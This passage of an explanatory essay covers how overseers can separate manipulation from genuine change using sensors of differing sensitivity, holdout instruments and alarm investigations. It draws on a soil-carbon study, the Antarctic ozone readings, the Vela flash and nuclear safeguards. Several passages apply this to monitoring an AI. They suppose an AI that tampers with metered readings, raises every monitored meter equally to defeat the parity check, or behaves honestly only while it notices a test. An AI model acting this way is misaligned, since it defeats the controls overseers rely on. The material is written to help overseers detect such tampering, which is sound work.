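where θ is the true value, *s* is the strength of the manipulation, and *αᵢ* is the sensitivity of sensor *i* to it. A real rise in θ raises every reading by the same amount, but manipulation raises each one in proportion to its sensitivity. The method requires the sensitivities to be known beforehand.

Ignoring errors for now, suppose two sensors have sensitivities of 1 and 3 and read 22 and 26. The true value contributes equally to both readings, so the difference of 4 must equal (3 − 1) × *s*. That gives *s* = 2, and subtracting the manipulation from the first reading gives θ = 20. If both sensors read 24, then *s* = 0 and θ = 24. The average reading is 24 in both cases, so a buyer who looked only at the average would pay the same whether or not the field had been manipulated.

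Now suppose both sensitivities are 2. A true value of 20 with a manipulation of 2 makes both sensors read 24, and so does a true value of 24 with no manipulation. Song and colleagues prove that manipulation can be distinguished from a real rise exactly when the sensitivities are not all equal. If they are equal, no payment rule based only on the readings can solve the problem either. A rule that never pays less for more carbon will never pay the manipulator less than it would have without the manipulation. A rule that punished high readings could deter manipulation, but it would stop paying for carbon.

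Sensitivities that differ only slightly satisfy the condition but give poor estimates. If each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, sensitivities of 1 and 3 give an error of 1.6 in θ, while sensitivities of 1 and 1.2 give an error of 7.8. When nobody manipulates, a plain average would have an error of only 0.7, so protecting against manipulation makes the estimate less precise in that case.

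Overseers can use the condition to choose a holdout more precisely than by just picking a different kind of sensor. The holdout's sensitivity to the manipulation should differ as much as possible from the monitored sensors' sensitivities, and ideally should be zero. A scale under the diamond has zero sensitivity to a picture in front of the camera, so it still weighs whatever is really there. If several manipulations are possible, the overseers need at least one more sensor than there are manipulations, and the sensitivities must differ enough to separate them all.

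#### A third sensor to test the model

Two sensors can measure *s* and θ only if the formula is right, and their readings can't be used to check the formula, because two readings with two unknowns always have an exact solution. Suppose the second sensor's sensitivity is really 5 instead of 3. If the sensors read 22 and 26, then *s* = 1 and θ = 21. An overseer who assumed a sensitivity of 3 would calculate *s* = 2 and θ = 20, which also fits the readings exactly.

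A third sensor with a sensitivity of 2 gives the overseer something to check. According to the wrong model it should read 20 + 2 × 2 = 24, and according to the right one 21 + 2 × 1 = 23. If it reads 23 and the errors are small, the overseer knows that the model has failed. For sensitivities of 1, 2 and 3, the test is whether

*Y*₁ − 2*Y*₂ + *Y*₃ = 0,

with the readings in order of sensitivity. This is a parity relation like the tank's mass balance, since both the true value and the manipulation cancel out of it.

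The test can fail because one of the sensitivities has changed, a sensor is faulty, or somebody has altered a single reading, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Passing is also inconclusive, because adding the same amount to all three readings leaves the sum at zero.

### Eight models and 37,280 soil spectra

To test the method, Song and colleagues used 37,280 European soil samples, each with a spectrum of its reflected light and a laboratory measurement of its carbon. As sensors, they used eight machine-learning models trained to predict the carbon from the spectrum. They then simulated extra moisture by darkening the spectra and deepening the bands where water absorbs light, and recorded how much each model's prediction changed. With the largest sensitivity scaled to 1, the smallest was 0.004, so the condition was met.

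Next they simulated readings from the formula, using carbon values from a European soil survey. The table shows how much each method overestimated the carbon when *s* was as large as the true value, and its average error when there was no manipulation.

| Method | Bias with full manipulation | Average error without manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by each model's accuracy | +57% | 24% |
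| Plain average | +53% | 25% |
| Median | +55% | 28% |
| Joint estimate of θ and *s* | −1.3% | 57% |

The 57% over-crediting figure follows almost directly from the assumptions. When *s* equals the true value, each reading rises by its sensitivity times that value, and the weighted average of the eight sensitivities is 0.57. The simulation shows how badly averaging fails if the formula is right and the manipulation is that strong, but not that a landowner could inflate a real measurement by 57%.

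Running the trained models on altered spectra is a more realistic test, because the models' responses don't have to follow the formula. Song and colleagues did this with 7,456 samples they had kept out of training. Simulated wetting lowered most predictions, so the simpler methods went from about 14% too high to between 47% and 55% too low. The joint estimate stayed between 17% and 26% too high, making it about seven times less sensitive to the moisture. Most of its remaining error comes from the models' tendency to overestimate carbon, which the method can't remove.

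The method is much better at correcting an estimate than at catching a particular manipulator. For soil with a typical carbon content of about 20 grams per kilogram, the estimate of *s* has a standard error of 18. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detects 29% of manipulations as large as the true value and 8% of those a fifth as large. These figures assume that the models' errors are independent. Since all eight models use the same spectrum, they probably share some errors, which would cancel when the readings are compared. For a manipulation half as large as the true value, a correlation of 0.9 between the errors raises the detection rate from 14% to 47%.

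Song and colleagues state other limits. They constructed the moisture effect from known absorption bands because no open dataset has measurements of the same soils both wet and dry. They don't know whether the sensitivities stay the same across seasons and soil types. A landowner might also find a different treatment that affects all eight models almost equally.

The guarantee doesn't cover tampering with individual readings, because each altered reading adds another unknown. This limit matters most for an AI that can rewrite its monitored meters, since it could raise them all by the same amount to imitate a real rise.

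Even a perfect estimate of *s* wouldn't prove that anyone had cheated. A dry summer has the same effect on the spectrum as a landowner drying the field. The estimate can separate a change in carbon from a change in moisture, but finding out who or what dried the soil takes other evidence.

### Low ozone over Antarctica

In 1984, NASA scientists had to decide whether strange satellite readings came from an instrument fault or a real change. The Nimbus-7 satellite measured ozone from the ultraviolet sunlight that the atmosphere scatters back into space. Calculating the amount of ozone from this light required assumptions about how ozone varies with height. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) describes 21 standard profiles that the program used, containing 200 to 650 Dobson units of ozone, where 100 units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre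 thick. The program flagged values far outside that range as unreliable. *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin, 2017) gives the lower limit as 180 units.

When the team processed the readings from October 1983, the program flagged a large share of those over Antarctica. Bhartia and McPeters date this to June 1984, while Gavin dates it to August. The team first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life of one year, but soon ruled out a malfunction. The normal readings from the rest of the world also counted against a general failure of the instrument. They didn't rule out an error in the conversion, because none of the standard profiles contained so little ozone.

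The team next compared the satellite's readings with those from a ground instrument at the South Pole station, which it had long trusted. The station had reported about 300 units for October 1983, which was normal for the place and roughly twice the satellite's values. The ground readings were wrong. Gavin writes that the operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument, and the station's scientists later withdrew the data.

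This comparison was a reasonable check, but its result was misleading. The disagreement showed that at least one instrument was wrong, but not which. If the team had corrected the satellite data to match the ground station, they would have erased the ozone hole from their data. An analyst can erase a real change in the ocean in the same way, by mistaking it for sensor drift.

The team instead waited for more data. The South Pole readings for October 1984 matched the satellite data, and in December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference planned for the following August. In May 1985, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published ground measurements from Halley Bay, which showed a large decline in spring ozone over several years. The satellite maps then showed that the loss extended across the continent.

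Other readings could have settled the question sooner. A Japanese station had recorded low ozone in 1982, but few people noticed its report. The international archive that NASA used did not include the Halley Bay readings. In October 1983 one of the British scientists, Jonathan Shanklin, wrote to NASA asking whether satellite data could confirm values of about 200 units. His letter went to a centre that didn't manage the satellite instruments, and in any case nobody would process that month's readings until the following year.

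NASA's software kept the low values it flagged, although a popular account says it threw them away. That account also says nobody noticed the values until the British paper came out, but how quickly people looked at them is disputed. In an interview that a reader quotes below Gavin's article, Farman recalled that the program had flagged about 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking. Bhartia and McPeters write that staff found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. They are defending their own organisation, but the conference summary, which the team wrote five months before the British paper appeared, supports them.

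The team extrapolated the standard profiles to process the low values. Later maps with better profiles changed some of the numbers but kept the same overall pattern. This is a reason for an overseer to store rejected readings and report how many there are, since a sudden rise in rejections can be the first sign of a real change.

### The flash over the southern ocean

In the Vela case, two sensors on the same satellite disagreed, and investigators never found a reading that settled the cause. The United States built the Vela satellites to detect nuclear explosions above ground, which a treaty had banned in 1963. On 22 September 1979, Vela 6911 recorded a double flash somewhere over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in air produces a brief flash and then a much longer one, because the hot gas turns from transparent to opaque and back again. The National Security Archive's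 *The Vela Incident* (2006) notes that Vela satellites had recorded 41 such double flashes before, and that later data had confirmed that each was a nuclear explosion.

The satellite carried two light sensors, one more sensitive than the other. Different readings were expected, but each reading on one sensor should always have corresponded to a particular reading on the other. The readings followed this relationship in 12 earlier explosions and during the first flash, but not during the second.

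#### Two explanations for the mismatch

A White House panel of scientists, chaired by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in May 1980 that the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion. Its main reason was the mismatch. The relationship holds for a distant source because it looks the same to both sensors, but an object a few metres away can look different to two sensors 30 centimetres apart. The panel suggested that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off particles, which then reflected sunlight into the sensors. The Vela satellites had recorded about a hundred other unexplained signals, and the panel thought this might be one more.

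A report from Sandia National Laboratories offered another explanation, that the flash was nuclear and background light had disturbed one sensor's reading of it. Sunlight reflected from the Earth also reached the sensors and was at least hundreds of times brighter than the flash. The electronics normally compensated for this light but stopped once a flash triggered a recording. As the satellite turned, the changing background then added to the signal or subtracted from it, affecting the more sensitive sensor more.

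This effect usually appeared after about 100 milliseconds, too late to explain the mismatch, because the second flash peaked at 53 milliseconds. But in tests on the ageing satellite after the event, it sometimes began after only 10 to 20 milliseconds, and once after 2.

#### The reanalysis

Wright and De Geer's *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017) re-examined the case using declassified reports. Its most damaging point is that the panel judged Vela 6911 by reference data from when the satellite was much newer. From July 1972 to March 1978, a memory fault cut off the second half of the satellite's recordings of nuclear explosions. Both sensors had last recorded a complete explosion in June 1972, seven years before the event. The only confirmed explosion between the end of the fault and the event was too faint to trigger the less sensitive sensor. The panel's report didn't mention the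 fault. Wright and De Geer allow that secrecy rules may have prevented the panel from explaining all its reasons.

The panel's comparison also could not show what a disturbed second flash would look like, because its curves for the 12 earlier explosions stopped where the background began to interfere. Laser tests had found both sensors to be working normally, but the laser pulse lasted about a millisecond, so the tests were a poor positive control for a fault that would appear only during a longer flash.

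Wright and De Geer also find the meteoroid explanation physically unlikely. Solar panels covered 24 of the satellite's 26 sides, and only an impact on one of the six panels next to the sensors could have sent debris promptly into their view. Most debris from such a brittle surface flies off at right angles to it, which here is away from the sensors. The expert panel presented no worked model of a debris cloud that produces both flashes.

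One of their calculations provides weaker evidence than they claim. Among 83 unexplained signals, they count 39 that were faint enough to resemble the 1979 event and 3 that lasted long enough. If the two properties are independent, the chance that an unexplained signal has both is 39/83 × 3/83, or 0.017. They give this as about one in 5,000, but it is about one in 59, so one or two such signals among 83 would not be surprising. A better argument is that none of the published unexplained signals had a first flash resembling that of a nuclear explosion on both sensors.

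They conclude that a nuclear explosion is the more probable cause, without completely ruling out the alternative. Their explanation also has a gap, because nobody can show that the background interfered during the event. The later tests show only that it could interfere early on this satellite.

#### The search for other evidence

After the alarm, the US government searched for other traces of an explosion. Two other working Vela satellites had recorded nothing, nor had two missile-warning satellites whose view partly overlapped Vela 6911's. This is weak evidence against an explosion, because clouds could have blocked the satellites' view or the explosion could have happened outside it. Aircraft looked for radioactive debris, and CIA staff collected leaves from trees in the region, apparently without success.

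Some searches did find something. A radio observatory in Puerto Rico had detected a disturbance moving north through the upper atmosphere. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency thought there was at most a 2% chance that it occurred then by coincidence. That figure would be more persuasive if they had predicted the disturbance before looking. If investigators search 30 independent records, each with a 2% chance of containing something equally odd, they have a 45% chance of finding at least one.

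*The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018), a companion article with the same main title, adds evidence from underwater sound and from iodine-131, a short-lived radioactive product of nuclear fission, in the thyroids of Australian sheep. This evidence is valuable because neither an electrical fault in the satellite nor a meteoroid striking it could have produced it. De Geer and Wright argue that the evidence supports a small nuclear test as a plausible explanation.

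### Investigating an alarm

Both cases suggest that after an alarm, overseers should first save the raw readings and check all the instruments involved, including the holdout. In the ozone case, the readings that looked normal were the wrong ones. In the Vela case, an incomplete record of the satellite's faults made the comparison look more reliable than it was.

The overseers should then list the possible explanations and what each one implies for a sensor that played no part in the alarm. In the tank example, the outflow meter reads 6 litres per minute while the pump draws 62 watts instead of 54. The pump check doesn't use the level gauge, so the overseers can use the gauge now. A technician closes the inlet by hand for half an hour, so that nobody has to trust the inlet meter, and connects a portable electricity meter to the pump.

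An outflow of 6 litres per minute removes 180 litres in 30 minutes and lowers the level by 90 mm. At 8 litres per minute, the tank loses 240 litres and the level falls by 120 mm.

| Explanation | Fall in level | Portable electricity meter |
|---|---|---|
| The outflow meter reads 2 litres per minute too low | 120 mm | 62 watts |
| Silt or wear makes the pump draw more power | 90 mm | 62 watts |
| The usual electricity meter reads 8 watts too high | 90 mm | 54 watts |

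Each explanation predicts a different pair of readings, and the 30 mm gap is about ten times the gauge's error. Writing the predictions down beforehand prevents the overseers from searching for whatever fits their favourite explanation. It also helps them notice when every explanation is wrong. For example, a fall of 105 mm would match none of the three, so they would have to consider a combination of causes or one they hadn't thought of.

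If the level falls by 120 mm, the overseers know that the outflow meter is wrong, but not whether it is worn or has been tampered with. They can then install a new meter with a sealed record, or disconnect the AI and run the pump by hand. If the error disappears as soon as the AI loses access, tampering becomes much more likely. If the error persists, the meter may be worn, or the AI may have changed the meter's settings earlier, so a technician should inspect those too.

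An AI that notices the test might behave honestly until it ends, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions when they detected a test, and the mismatch would disappear. Overseers should not assume that the problem is then fixed. Silt would not clear in response to a test, so the disappearance is some evidence of tampering, although an intermittent fault could also stop during the test by chance.

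#### Recording the verdict

The verdict should be instrument fault, genuine change, tampering or unexplained. After a genuine change, the overseers need a new calibration run, and after an unexplained alarm they should leave the baseline unchanged.

A verdict is more useful if the investigators state how sure they are. Wright and De Geer cite a member of the Ruina panel who said its members began at odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a nuclear explosion and ended at 4 to 1 against. The final odds leave a 20% chance of a nuclear test, which a plain "no" would have hidden. The record should also include the raw readings, the predictions and the faults found, so that others can reopen the case. NASA's team could reprocess the ozone readings because the program had kept them, but nobody can recover the half-recordings that Vela 6911 lost.

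Investigations take time, so overseers can't investigate every alarm in this much detail when false alarms are frequent. Kimpson lists how often to investigate as an open question in checking AI chips. One reasonable approach is to check the instruments quickly after every alarm and bring in the unused sensor when that check finds nothing.

### Anomalies in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards inspectors check whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. They treat an anomaly as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation, because innocent causes can produce the same anomaly. Suppose a plant's books show 1,000 kilograms of material and inspectors measure 997. Somebody may have taken 3 kilograms, but measurement error, material stuck inside pipes, or clerical mistakes could also explain the difference. If the measurement error alone has a standard deviation of 3 kilograms,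 about one inspection in six would find a shortfall at least that large even when nothing had been taken.

If inspectors treated every such shortfall as proof that material was missing, they would accuse many honest states and give all of them a reason to press for wider tolerances. Ignoring these shortfalls would let a state remove a little material each year. Inspectors can avoid both mistakes by measuring again, examining the records and asking the operator for an explanation they can test. A refusal to allow a second measurement would add to the concern, but it wouldn't prove that material was missing.

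Overseers of an AI can match their response to the evidence in the same way. Closing the tank's outlet for an hour does little harm if the alarm is false, so they can do it at once. Retraining or replacing the AI is harder to undo and can destroy evidence of what it did, so they should wait for the verdict unless waiting is too dangerous.
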